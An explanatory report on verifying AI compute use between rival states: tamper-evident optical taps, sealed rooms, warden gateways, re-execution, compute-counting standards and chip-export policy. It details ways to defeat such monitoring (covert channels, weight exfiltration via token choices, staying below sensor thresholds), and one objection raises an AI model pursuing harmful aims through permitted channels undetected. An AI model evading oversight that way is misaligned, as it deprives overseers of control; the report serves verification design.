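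The company now has to supply the traffic behind the selected hashes, along with the relevant part of the manifest and the settings needed to repeat the job exactly, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was processing together. Each cluster hashes the traffic to confirm it is genuine, reassembles the letter and its translation, and reruns the model to see whether it produces the same translation.

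Each cluster then checks whether the job was lawful. Checking that the model is on the approved list is fairly easy. Simple keyword searches miss too many banned uses, so Cankaya proposes inspector agents, AI systems that read the recovered text and judge its purpose.

If the clusters agree, they release a verdict in a format that both sides have approved. The verdict on an honest translation may contain only the hashes that the verifier selected, while the verdict on a suspected violation could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier doesn't see the letter or the model's weights in either case.

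This check can fail in three ways. The company may be unable to produce data that match the hashes, which counts as failing the challenge outright. The repeated job may give a different answer, because of a technical fault or because the company lied about the job. Or the clusters may disagree, in which case they release no verdict and the two sides have to investigate.

Even a disagreement can leak information. The verifier could program its cluster to disagree whenever a particular bit of the model's weights is 1, and the missing verdict would reveal that bit. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they suspect a deliberate leak.

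A verifier may also be unable to make a fast AI chip that it trusts. Cankaya proposes combining an untrusted but fast commercial AI chip with a small, simple controller that the verifier trusts. The controller gives the chip the job's inputs but withholds the answer that the company recorded. A sabotaged chip therefore can't copy that answer and has to do the computation correctly to produce a match.

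### How each side watches the other's equipment

The company needs to see exactly what the verifier's tap sends out. A fibre splitter makes this possible without electronics. The simplest kind is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. One branch carries the hashes to the verifier and the other carries an identical copy to the company. Inspectors can examine the join under a microscope.

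Comparing the hashes isn't enough, because light can carry a message in other ways. The tap could delay some pulses or change their wavelength while still sending the correct hashes. So the company adds a relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, removing any changes made to the original beam. The relay can also release the hashes in batches or at random times to destroy messages hidden in the timing.

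But the company's relay could now alter the hashes. To detect this, a second splitter, placed after the relay, returns a copy to the verifier's tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. Each side can then check the other's device, which it distrusts, by examining that device's output.

The verifier's selections must reach the sealed room without giving the room's computers a way to send secrets back. Cankaya uses a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. The sender has a laser but no light detector, and the receiver has a detector but no laser. An optical component between them blocks light travelling back toward the sender, and the company can also use splitters to watch for any that gets through.

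These arrangements make both kinds of attack harder. A company that disabled the tap would leave an obvious gap in the stream of hashes. To cheat unnoticed, it would have to make the verifier's device produce false hashes that pass later checks. To steal the weights, a verifier would have to get a signal past the company's relay, find another way through the walls, or corrupt an inspector or guard.

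### What the design takes for granted

The tap is useful only if the pod has no other connection to the outside. If someone adds a hidden cable or radio transmitter, the hashes will still be correct but the record will be incomplete. The most important assumption is therefore continuous physical monitoring. Guards, cameras or sensors must watch who enters the building and what equipment they touch, as well as the wiring of the taps and the outer perimeter. Other sensors, supplied by the verifier, detect unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers. They send the verifier only an alarm.

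Inspectors also examine the optical parts at random. If an examination would destroy a part, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory. Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals as an extra precaution, because he doesn't expect researchers to make them reliable against a capable state soon. He suggests that guards and inspectors come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

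Blocking every hidden signal is unrealistic, so Cankaya aims to keep secret communication from the company's servers below a few kilobits a second by filtering power lines and jamming radio signals. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The results of a smaller job, or a short message about them, could still get through.

The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the company's weights and customer data there, and a leak of only a few bits could matter. Protecting three racks is manageable, but an agreement might cover many data centres, and a sealed room in each would mean many places to guard. Sharing a room between data centres would leave fewer to guard, but secret data would have to leave the company's sites. Cankaya's basic design keeps all confidential data on site, even when it is encrypted,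 but he doesn't settle which arrangement governments would consider safer.

He also assumes that both sides are covert adversaries, meaning they would cheat only if they expected not to be caught. Such an opponent can still build a replica of the equipment and practise attacks on it in private. The draft doesn't specify how to install the equipment securely or how to power it without creating another hidden channel.

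The design also suits inference better than training. An inference pod can keep its heaviest traffic inside the monitored area, so the taps have to handle only requests, answers and other outside communication. Training may spread over the whole cluster, in which case the verifier would have to treat the cluster as one sealed unit or tap its internal links, which carry far more data. Engineers still have to establish whether passive splitters work reliably at those data rates.

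### Three alternatives and what they require both sides to trust

#### A secure gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for a data centre's outside connections. It is closely related to the taps in the MIRI-published design and could serve as one of them. Its distinctive part is an active warden, which rewrites packets to remove hidden messages.

Each packet carries addressing and control fields as well as its contents. Some of these fields can take almost any value, so the company could use them to send secret data. The warden replaces their values with random numbers and keeps track of the changes so that communication still works. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

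If either side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them. The gateway therefore uses a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ:

0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100

Neither side can choose the result, because each must commit to its own number first. Both can then watch the gateway's output through splitters to check that the warden used the agreed value.

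The warden can't rewrite the model's answers without changing the service, and a dishonest company could hide data in them. It might choose between two words that were almost equally likely, knowing that the verifier would blame the difference on rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape in this way even if the verifier re-executes the work. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is:

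200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an attacker could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and the attacker controls all the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that fake hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day. Answers could carry far more, so the gateway depends heavily on exact re-execution, which would leave the company far less room to pass off hidden data as rounding differences.

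The gateway also can't directly prevent secret work. It is meant to stop the company from getting the results out, so a secret job may still be worthwhile if its results fit into a very short message. The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages coming into the data centre.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device. Their software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built wardens that handle links of that speed, but those have a single trusted owner. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Like the MIRI-published design, the gateway requires both sides to trust optical splitters and the physical monitoring of the site, but not a shared processor. The two sides would need a separate facility to examine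 the recorded data.

#### A jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues propose such a facility, a neutral data centre that the two states would build, maintain and guard together. The company's records would arrive encrypted, and the checking software would delete them afterwards.

The neutral centre can also protect the verifier's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. In the centre, the model can be tested without either side seeing the other's material.

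This arrangement requires more trust in chips than the MIRI-published design. The neutral centre relies on confidential computing, a commercial chip feature that shields data from the machine's owner. Harack and colleagues warn that a state skilled in cyber attacks might find flaws in it, and that Nvidia didn't design the version on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Both sides would therefore need to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously. They would also have to accept secret data leaving the company's site, though only in encrypted form.

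In return, the two states could concentrate their strongest security in a few places. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral centres in different countries, so that the parties can repeat a disputed check elsewhere. They also suggest locking a newly trained model with one key from each side until the model passes verification. Needing the verifier's key to use the model would give the company a strong reason to answer questions quickly, but it would also let the verifier delay a valuable product.

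Software must do all the checking unless the parties find a safe way to add human judgement. Harack and colleagues also say that the system couldn't, on its own, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious gap because AI agents routinely use such tools. A model that can browse the web can send data out and bring data in as part of its normal work.

A military may want to hide where its computers are as well as what they do. For this case, Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data centre in a standard shipping container. Both sides would inspect it before its owner moved it to a secret location, and it would keep sending proof that nobody had tampered with it.

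Even the tamper sensors could give away the container's location. A verifier might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, time how long the sensors took to register it, and repeat this from a few places to work out where the container was. Shielding and less precise sensors might help.

#### Guarantee processors beside the AI chips

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) design encloses a "guarantee processor" with the AI chip. Because the processor's rules are in software, the parties could change them without replacing the hardware. Some versions could block a forbidden job from running, whereas a tap can only provide evidence of it afterwards.

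The AI chip doesn't have to be trustworthy, so the design could cover older chips and chips too complex to inspect. But both sides have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure, which again raises the problem of finding electronics that both can trust. The prover has to believe the processor isn't leaking secrets, and the verifier has to believe the prover hasn't altered it.

Harack and colleagues call FlexHEG more speculative than existing confidential computing. Putting new mechanisms inside AI chips might require help from makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and years to replace existing chips. Equipment outside the chip could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work.

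| Arrangement | Where the records are examined | What both sides have to trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI-published design | A sealed room at the prover's site | Optical parts, enclosures and continuous physical monitoring; each side also trusts its own computer | Draft design |
| Secure gateway | A separate facility | Optical splitters and the absence of other ways out; each side also trusts its own devices | Detailed design with a small software simulation |
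| Jointly verified data centre | A neutral site | The jointly inspected chips, the reviewed code and the site's security | Proposal using some existing technology |
| FlexHEG | Beside the AI chip | The guarantee processor, its code and its enclosure | Speculative design |

The MIRI-published design looks best suited to states that won't rely on each other's electronics, but it requires them to accept foreign equipment and constant surveillance inside their data centres. FlexHEG could be less intrusive if someone could make a processor that both sides trusted. Existing chips may already be good enough for companies and friendly governments.

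### What the OpenMined demonstration showed

OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried out the last of these situations by running code they had inspected together on private data. Harack reports that each party kept its own data hidden from the others.

Confidential computing could give outside evaluators much better access to AI models. Developers usually only let them ask questions and read the answers. With confidential computing, evaluators could run tests on the weights or training data without seeing either. Harack thinks companies and public institutes could already use the approach on a large scale.

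But the participants in the demonstration were cooperating. It showed that organisations could run an agreed computation on hidden data, which is roughly what has to happen inside a sealed room or neutral data centre. It didn't show that the developer had declared all its other workloads, or that the data came from the model customers use. To establish those things, a verifier would need commitments and monitoring of the developer's own chips.

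The demonstration also did not show that the method would survive an attack by a hostile state, and Harack doubts that it would. It is therefore encouraging evidence for domestic audits but much weaker evidence for an agreement between rivals.

### Objections to the MIRI-published design

#### Training across several sites

One commenter on Cankaya's draft asked whether the system would have to ban training runs that use several data centres. Data leaving one site might go to unmonitored chips instead of the declared second site. The commenter suggested monitoring both ends and requiring the hashes of the outgoing and incoming data to match.

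Cankaya replied that this was a tricky case, because the sites would exchange enormous amounts of data over links that are hard to guard. He expects future clusters to be large enough that companies probably won't need to train across sites. If they do, inspectors could tap a random selection of links at times the company can't predict.

Harack and colleagues assume the opposite, as one of several deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to spread training over distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, an agreement can't treat multi-site training as rare, and the untested sampling method will become much more important.

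#### The cost of exact re-execution

Another commenter argued that exact re-execution would force companies to control every part of their software, from mathematical libraries to data processing. One unpredictable component could prevent the results from matching, and each update might introduce another. Honest companies would have to do this extra work too, which could encourage them to move important jobs to unmonitored chips.

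Cankaya answered that inference is usually repeatable under the same conditions. In his own tests, the only true unpredictability came from operations whose order depended on which part of the chip finished first. He added that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had made the inference code for its V4 model fully repeatable, and that developers have their own reason to want repeatability, because it makes training more stable.

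The commenter accepted the answer for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the previous ones. Cankaya also thinks it makes sense to start with inference and audit finished models until checks on training are ready. This would make the system easier to introduce, but a secret training run might go unnoticed until somebody tried to use the model.

#### Undeclared sites and deceptive models

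The taps can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter therefore argued that even a system without jointly trusted chips needs a jointly trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that tracking was very important, but left it out of his design because he thinks the solution is more political than technical.

The draft also assumes that only people would cheat. A commenter pointed out that an AI model might pursue harmful aims through permitted channels without its owner's knowledge. The hashes would match and re-execution would succeed, because the record would accurately show what the model did. The threat of detection might not deter the model, since it might not care about later consequences. To find this behaviour, the inspectors would have to understand the purpose of the model's answers, as well as confirm that the model produced them.

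#### Too many false alarms

The inspector agents could also raise false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened one million and the agents wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the two governments would face 100 false accusations every day. One commenter warned that a cheating company could make its violations look like the usual mistakes until the verifier learned to ignore them.

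Cankaya's draft calls for tests to identify common false alarms, and for an agreed investigation procedure that can distinguish an error from cheating. Another commenter objected that the agents' error rate limits what any procedure can establish. The objection is strongest for bans on particular uses, where an agent has to judge what somebody intended. A rule that allows only listed models is much easier to audit, because the model's identity can be checked in the sealed room without interpreting the customer's letter.

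## Which standards would the parties have to share?

Suppose two auditors examine the same training run at the company with 10,000 chips. They read the same records and make no arithmetic mistakes. One reports 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations, below the cap of 5 × 10²⁵. The other reports 5.2 × 10²⁵ and concludes that the company broke the rule.

Both began with a common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model:

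C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

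The first auditor stopped there. The second also counted the calculations that the software had repeated to save memory, which raised her count from six operations to eight, or 4.0 × 10²⁵ in total. She then added 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for a later job at another site that trained the finished model further. The first auditor had treated that job as a separate run.

| | Repeated calculations left out | Repeated calculations included |
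|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Main run and later job | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

With these invented figures, the company exceeds the cap under only one of the four combinations. The auditors could also disagree about whether the log is true. If rerunning part of the training gives results that differ from the original in the last few digits, one auditor may attribute the difference to rounding while the other reports a false record. The parties need to settle such questions before the training run, because afterwards each will know which answer favors it.

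### What the parties would have to agree on

Every check depends on the exact wording of the claim. "We trained a model below the cap" doesn't identify the model, the chips or the dates. A better claim lists the chips by serial number, gives the start and end times, and identifies the finished model by its hash. If the claim is that a data centre served only an approved model, DiFR can detect whether the model was compressed, but the parties have to decide whether a compressed copy still counts as the approved model.

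Small details in a definition can exclude a whole data centre from a rule. Ansari describes a US reporting rule, revoked in January 2025, for clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. The rule did not cover a cluster with equally powerful chips but slower connections.

Besides repeated calculations, the rule for counting operations has to cover models that use only part of their network for each token. With the version of Llama 4 Maverick in the FlashProve test, an auditor who counted all the weights would overstate the computing more than twentyfold. The parties also need to decide how to count operations on less precise numbers, and whether to include work that the company discarded after a chip failed.

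They then need a rule for adding jobs together. A simple rule would link two jobs if the second starts from weights that the first produced. This would cover the later job in the example, but not distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Ansari lists distillation as a way around a computing threshold, along with further training of a finished model and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. A rule that linked every model trained on another model's answers would be too broad, because text from the internet now contains many such answers.

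The company needs to declare all this in a fixed format, because a hash depends on every character. Writing a number as 3e25 instead of 3.0e25 gives a completely different hash, even though the value is the same.

The parties also have to choose a hash function. The US government's SHA-256 and China's SM3 both produce 256-bit strings, and two rivals that distrusted each other's choice could record both hashes. They need a common way to combine hashes, too. In a Merkle tree, software hashes each record, hashes the resulting strings in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. The company hands over only that string. It can later prove that a record was in the set by revealing the record and one hash from each level, or about 20 hashes for a million records.

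Commitments need deadlines, because a company that can wait a week could use that time to fabricate a log. The parties also have to decide how long the company must keep the underlying data. If it saves a five-terabyte checkpoint every three hours for 90 days, the 720 checkpoints take up 3,600 terabytes, which it can't delete until the checking period ends.

To repeat a stretch of training, the verifier needs the type and number of chips, the way the software divided the work between them, the software versions, the order of the data and any random seeds. It also needs a checkpoint that includes both the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to determine how far each weight moves at the next step.

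How closely the results should match depends on how much they vary between runs when nobody is cheating. A company that supplies the measurements of this variation could use unusually erratic software to get a looser tolerance, so both sides should be able to reproduce the measurements on each type of chip.

The sampling rule determines how many stretches the verifier repeats. If a tenth of the 720 stretches were false, checking 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one was false, the chance would be about 4%. Repeating 30 stretches takes about 4% of the computing used in the original run, which would take a checking cluster with 200 chips of the same type about six months. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computing needed to repeat each stretch but require more storage.

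Finally, the parties have to agree on what a verdict can contain. Its results should come from a short list of permitted options, which leaves little room for hidden messages, and it should state which parts of the claim nobody checked.

### A sample declaration and verdict

The company's declaration might look like this. All the values are illustrative.

| Field | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training model M, including all linked jobs, took less than 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
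| Chips and dates | The 10,000 chips on list R, from 1 March to 29 May |
| Counting rule | Six operations per active weight per token, leaving out repeated calculations |
| Linking rule | Include any job that starts from weights produced by another listed job |
| Main run | 500 billion weights, all active, and 10 trillion tokens: 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Linked jobs | One later job at site B: 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations |
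| Commitments | 720 checkpoints, each hashed within 10 minutes, with data kept for 12 months |
| Settings | Chip types, software versions, division of work, data order and seeds in file F |
| Tolerance | Repeated weights differ from recorded weights by at most 0.1% on average |
| Sampling | 30 stretches of the main run, chosen at random after the final commitment |

The verifier repeats the sample and finds one mismatch. The company says file F listed the wrong version of a software library. The stretch matches once the verifier uses the right version.

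| Field | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Commitments | All 720 arrived on time, and the data for the 30 sampled stretches matched their hashes |
| Repeated work | 29 stretches matched at the first attempt, and one matched after a permitted correction |
| Main run | Confirmed at the agreed level of sampling |
| Linked job | Not checked |
| Overall claim | Not yet confirmed |
| Outside the check | Undeclared jobs and sites, and code or data designed to mislead the verifier |

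Both auditors would now reach a declared total of 3.9 × 10²⁵. The verdict still doesn't confirm the overall claim, because that claim includes the job at site B, which nobody has checked. The standard also has to limit corrections, or a company could keep changing the settings until a false record fell within the tolerance.

### What existing standards cover

The parties could reuse parts of existing standards, but those standards weren't written to establish what workload a chip ran. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) surveyed 84 standards and specifications from 19 organisations and found none with rules for sampling workloads, re-executing them or deciding how much statistical confidence is enough. It also found none that applied Merkle trees to records of server activity. It classed only 12 as applicable to GPUs, although another 47 weren't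 tied to a particular kind of processor.

Ruiloba Portilla did this survey in a mentored research programme, using AI tools to find the standards and judge whether they were adequate. The survey may therefore have missed something, but the gaps it identifies are consistent with what the main schemes were designed to do.

#### Attestation standards

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) is a general plan for attestation published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It separates the jobs that different parties do. Under this plan, a chip in the company's data centre would produce signed evidence about its own state. The chip maker would vouch for the signing key, and the firmware's author would supply the hashes of approved firmware. A checker would compare the evidence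 with those hashes and pass the result to whoever had to act on it, such as a regulator.

The plan also covers machines made of many parts. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large internet router in which one main unit collects evidence from the others and sends it on. A server could collect and send on evidence from its chips in the same way, and a cluster could do so for its servers.

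This division of roles could carry over almost unchanged. But RFC 9334 is informational, not a binding standard, and is deliberately neutral about "the content of Claims". Such a system could carry a workload declaration, but somebody else would have to define the declaration's fields. Even the format for listing approved firmware hashes was unfinished in early 2026, when the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still included it as a draft.

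Two narrower standards deal with individual devices. DICE, from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, gives a chip an identity that depends on its firmware. The chip combines a built-in secret with a hash of the first firmware it loads:

S = H(device secret, H(firmware))

Under DICE, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, a chip derives its keys from a secret that depends on its firmware, so altered firmware produces different keys. SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to prove its identity and report hashes of its firmware. Together they can show that a particular chip started with particular firmware, but not which model it later trained.

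Chip makers also implement attestation differently. Ruiloba Portilla found no single protocol that works across the protected environments of Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V processors. Many systems attest only when a program starts, which is a weakness for a training run that lasts 90 days.

#### Security certificates

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption, signing and hashing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cyber-security agency jointly run the programme that validates products against it. The parties could use the standard to assess the part of a network tap or chip that protects its keys. A validated device can still sign a false declaration, because the tests don't check whether what it signs is true.

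The Common Criteria are broader. Licensed laboratories test a product's security, a national body issues a certificate, and the other member countries recognise it. The Common Criteria website listed 36 member countries in August 2026, of which 18, including the United States, issue certificates. China is not a member. A signing ceremony for new members was due in September 2026, so the total may have risen.

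An agreement on AI could copy this system of mutual recognition so that a company doesn't have to repeat the same test in every country. But mutual recognition would be harder between rivals. On its *Common Criteria* page, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns buyers not to judge a product's risk from its assessment alone, but to consider its country of origin too. If members of the arrangement take that precaution, neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to trust a tap from the other's country just because it is certified.

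The system can also struggle to keep up with changing products. The Common Criteria's *News and Events* page explains that the UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to its wider security work, and because there was little demand from developers and buyers. AI chips receive frequent firmware updates, so a verifier would need to know whether a certificate covered the version in use.

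#### Firmware reviews for data centres

In 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), a community of data-centre operators and equipment makers, launched its S.A.F.E. programme, which it designed around such updates. A device maker chooses an approved reviewer to examine its firmware and design documents, and one review can serve many customers. Microsoft, which introduced the programme with Google and OCP, says that earlier audits usually gave assurance only to individual data-centre operators. The *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page lists GPUs among the devices the programme is meant for.

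Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from a reviewer's side. The review can have three levels, covering faults within a component, the boundaries between components, and resistance to physical attack. In one physical test, their team disturbed a device's main chip to try to get past secure boot, and soon established that such an attack was plausible. This matters for workload verification because attestation usually relies on the chip having started correctly.

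The reviewer gives the maker a detailed private report and can prepare a short signed one for publication. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* page, which advertises the company's own reviews, says the public report identifies the firmware by its hash and is machine-readable. A workload verdict could use much the same format and the same split between public results and private details, which lets a company show its source code to a reviewer without publishing it.

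The rules on publication would have to change. Kondziela and colleagues stress that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result, and that nothing becomes public unless the device maker asks for it. Under an AI agreement, the publication rule would let a company commission a check and withhold an unfavourable result.

A companion document called S.O.L.I.D. now provides the missing requirements. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes one reviewer's services, OCP released the first version in January 2026. S.O.L.I.D. calls for devices to report firmware hashes through SPDM, and for accelerators such as GPUs to have a root of trust, a small protected component that the other security checks rely on. These features would support attestation, but they don't record workloads.

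| Scheme | Who takes part | What it covers | What an AI agreement could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | The IETF community | Roles and messages for attestation | The division of roles |
| DICE and SPDM | Two industry bodies | Device identity and firmware | Signed evidence from each chip |
| FIPS 140-3 | US and Canadian government agencies | Cryptographic hardware and software | Tests of key protection |
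| Common Criteria | 36 countries, without China | Product security | Mutual recognition of test results |
| S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D. | Data-centre operators, equipment makers and approved reviewers | Device security, especially firmware | Signed short reports and repeated reviews |

### Writing one standard for several kinds of chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei chips don't all add numbers in the same order or run the same software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, concluded that verification tools have to adapt to different chips and ways of connecting them.

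The simplest approach would be a common core with a separate annex for each type of chip. The core would define claims, declarations, commitments and verdicts, none of which need to depend on the hardware. Each annex would explain how to count operations on that chip, which settings to record and how much honest runs vary. A verifier would still need access to the same type of chip for the closest comparison.

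Chip makers would have to contribute to the annexes because they know their hardware best. They already cooperate on some of the foundations. IOActive names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founders of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that S.O.L.I.D. prefers. Ansari notes that researchers have also suggested using Caliptra in the guarantee processor of a FlexHEG device. Huawei isn't among the founders, and a rival government may not accept a design from four American companies even if it can read the code.

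Even American companies have much left to agree on. In an early draft of *GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google write that GPU management "is not standardized", which makes each new design slow to introduce. They propose formats to make GPUs easier to operate. With suitable additions, these formats could also let auditors collect the same readings from different makers' chips.

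Ruiloba Portilla considers the IETF a natural place to combine attestation, secure data transfer and audit logs. The IETF could write the message formats, but governments would have to decide whether distillation counts toward a treaty limit, because an engineering group has no authority to do so. If the agreement included China, governments would also need a forum where Chinese experts could help write the rules. The International Organization for Standardization has both American and Chinese members, so it is a more plausible forum than the Common Criteria arrangement.

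### When to fix the rules

Companies need some standards early because hardware takes years to change. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on these tools can't wait until governments need them, because new features take so long to reach commercial production. Similarly, according to Semiconductor Engineering, security requirements are expensive or even impossible to add to a finished chip.

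Delay also encourages each maker to build its own system. Ruiloba Portilla warns that a government would then have to either name particular products in its rules, which could lock buyers into them, or accept several systems that offer different levels of assurance.

Setting standards early risks making a poor method a legal requirement. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations shows how this can happen. Ansari reports that the AI Act allows the threshold to be changed but has no formula for changing it automatically. He cites researchers who recommend raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. A fixed tolerance for re-execution could likewise become outdated when software changes, and a mistake built into a chip would be harder to correct than a number in a law.

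The parties don't have to agree on every standard at once. There is little reason to delay a common format for declarations, because hashing and Merkle trees are mature and declarations can carry version numbers. The tolerances and tests for hidden training are much less settled, so they could go into annexes that expire unless the parties renew them. As a similar safeguard, the Common Criteria arrangement moves certificates to an archive after five years.

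OCP also worked in stages, introducing a review process in 2023 and detailed requirements in 2026. This let reviews begin sooner, but buyers had to decide for themselves which security features were essential. Rival governments would find that harder to accept than cloud companies did. If the governments began checks without agreed criteria, they would at least have to label the results as trials, not findings of compliance.

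Ruiloba Portilla suggests starting with the ordinary processors that manage AI chips and keep their logs, while standards for GPUs develop. This could test the formats and procedures at a modest cost. The evidence about the workload itself would be weak, because the managing processor may record the job it requested but not what the GPUs did.

### Public tests and published failures

The parties would need a public test suite as well as a shared written standard, because two auditors' software could follow the same standard and still reach different verdicts. The suite would be a collection of records for which the correct verdicts are already known. It could include records of honest runs on each type of chip, and of runs in which somebody had swapped the model, skipped training steps or left out a linked job. Developers would have to show that their checking program gave the right verdicts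 on these records before it was used in a real audit. The suite would also expose ambiguous rules, because competent teams would interpret them differently and their programs would give different verdicts.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that tests can be public even though publishing them shows cheats what to avoid. He uses the example of cryptography. The algorithms that protect US government systems are public, and NIST developed its newest standards in the open, which he thinks is why people trust them. Taylor helped establish the US government's AI safety work at NIST and now runs an AI company. He is writing about tests of AI models rather than workloads.

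A cryptographic system can be public because its key stays secret. Similarly, a company can know how re-execution works, as long as it doesn't know in advance which parts of its log the verifier will choose to rerun.

Publishing every detail works less well for sensors. A cheat who knows the alarm level of a monitor like Kimpson's can practise staying below it. Keeping the exact level secret might help for a while, but the chips' owner could build a copy of the monitor and experiment. Independent researchers can find such weaknesses only if they have enough information to try the same attacks. The best compromise may be to publish the method and most of the test cases, but hold back the rest for checking new software.

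Failed tests should be published too. If companies report only their successes, a buyer can't tell a tool that survived ten attacks from one that survived one and failed nine. The Lucid testbed's commitment to publish failures is therefore more useful than S.A.F.E.'s rule, which lets the device maker decide whether to publish them.

Publication can wait until the maker has had time to fix a fault. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) allows a maker to hold back findings, typically for 90 days. That may be enough time for a software update but not for fixing a flaw in the chip itself. For a chip flaw, the parties could publish that the device failed and share the details of the attack only with people who have to protect existing equipment.

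Rival governments would have a further reason for secrecy, since one that discovers how to fool a monitoring device may prefer to keep the method for its own use. An agreement can require that government to report the flaw, but the other side may never learn that it knew about it. Tests by independent teams are therefore valuable even if both governments promise to share what they find.

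## What must each party do, and what holds it back?

With agreed standards, the company with 10,000 chips would know what to declare. Other people would still have to fit the meters, open the server rooms and hand over their records, and most of them have something to lose by doing so. Governments have begun to pressure some of them, mainly through US export rules. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026, none of which requires anyone to check what a chip computed.

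| Measure | Status | What it checks | Does it show what the chips ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on H200 exports | In force since January 2026 | Chip performance, buyers and their security | No, although sellers must vouch for some promises about use |
| US rule on remote access | In force since November 2026 | Who can use large foreign data centres | No, although two conditions depend on use |
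| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the US defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass | Chip location | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Nvidia is making it compulsory for some customers | Chip identity, location and condition | Only how busy they were |
| White House accord | Voluntary | AI companies' internal controls | Only if an auditor chooses to look |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has committed to them | Safety practices inside a company | Perhaps, if they can see the job records |
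| US–China incident channel | The governments are still setting it up | Accidents that one side reports | No |

### Chip makers

A chip maker would have to give every chip an identity that its owner can't copy, keep track of sales, and explain how its hardware counts and rounds. It mainly risks losing sales, because a buyer who suspects that a chip sends information to a foreign government may choose another brand. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States a back door into secure systems, which Nvidia denies.

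By contrast, a US bill introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require a way of locating advanced chips after export. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal that the chip sends when it connects. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that it was also the cheapest. Sworn statements need no new technology, but the government would have to take the companies' word.

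The US semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling it untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could certainly do it. They never put this in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it, but if Foster's account is right, the obstacle was not mainly technical.

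Nvidia's incentives changed in November. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later. On 30 November, just before Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, ten times the size of our company's cluster.

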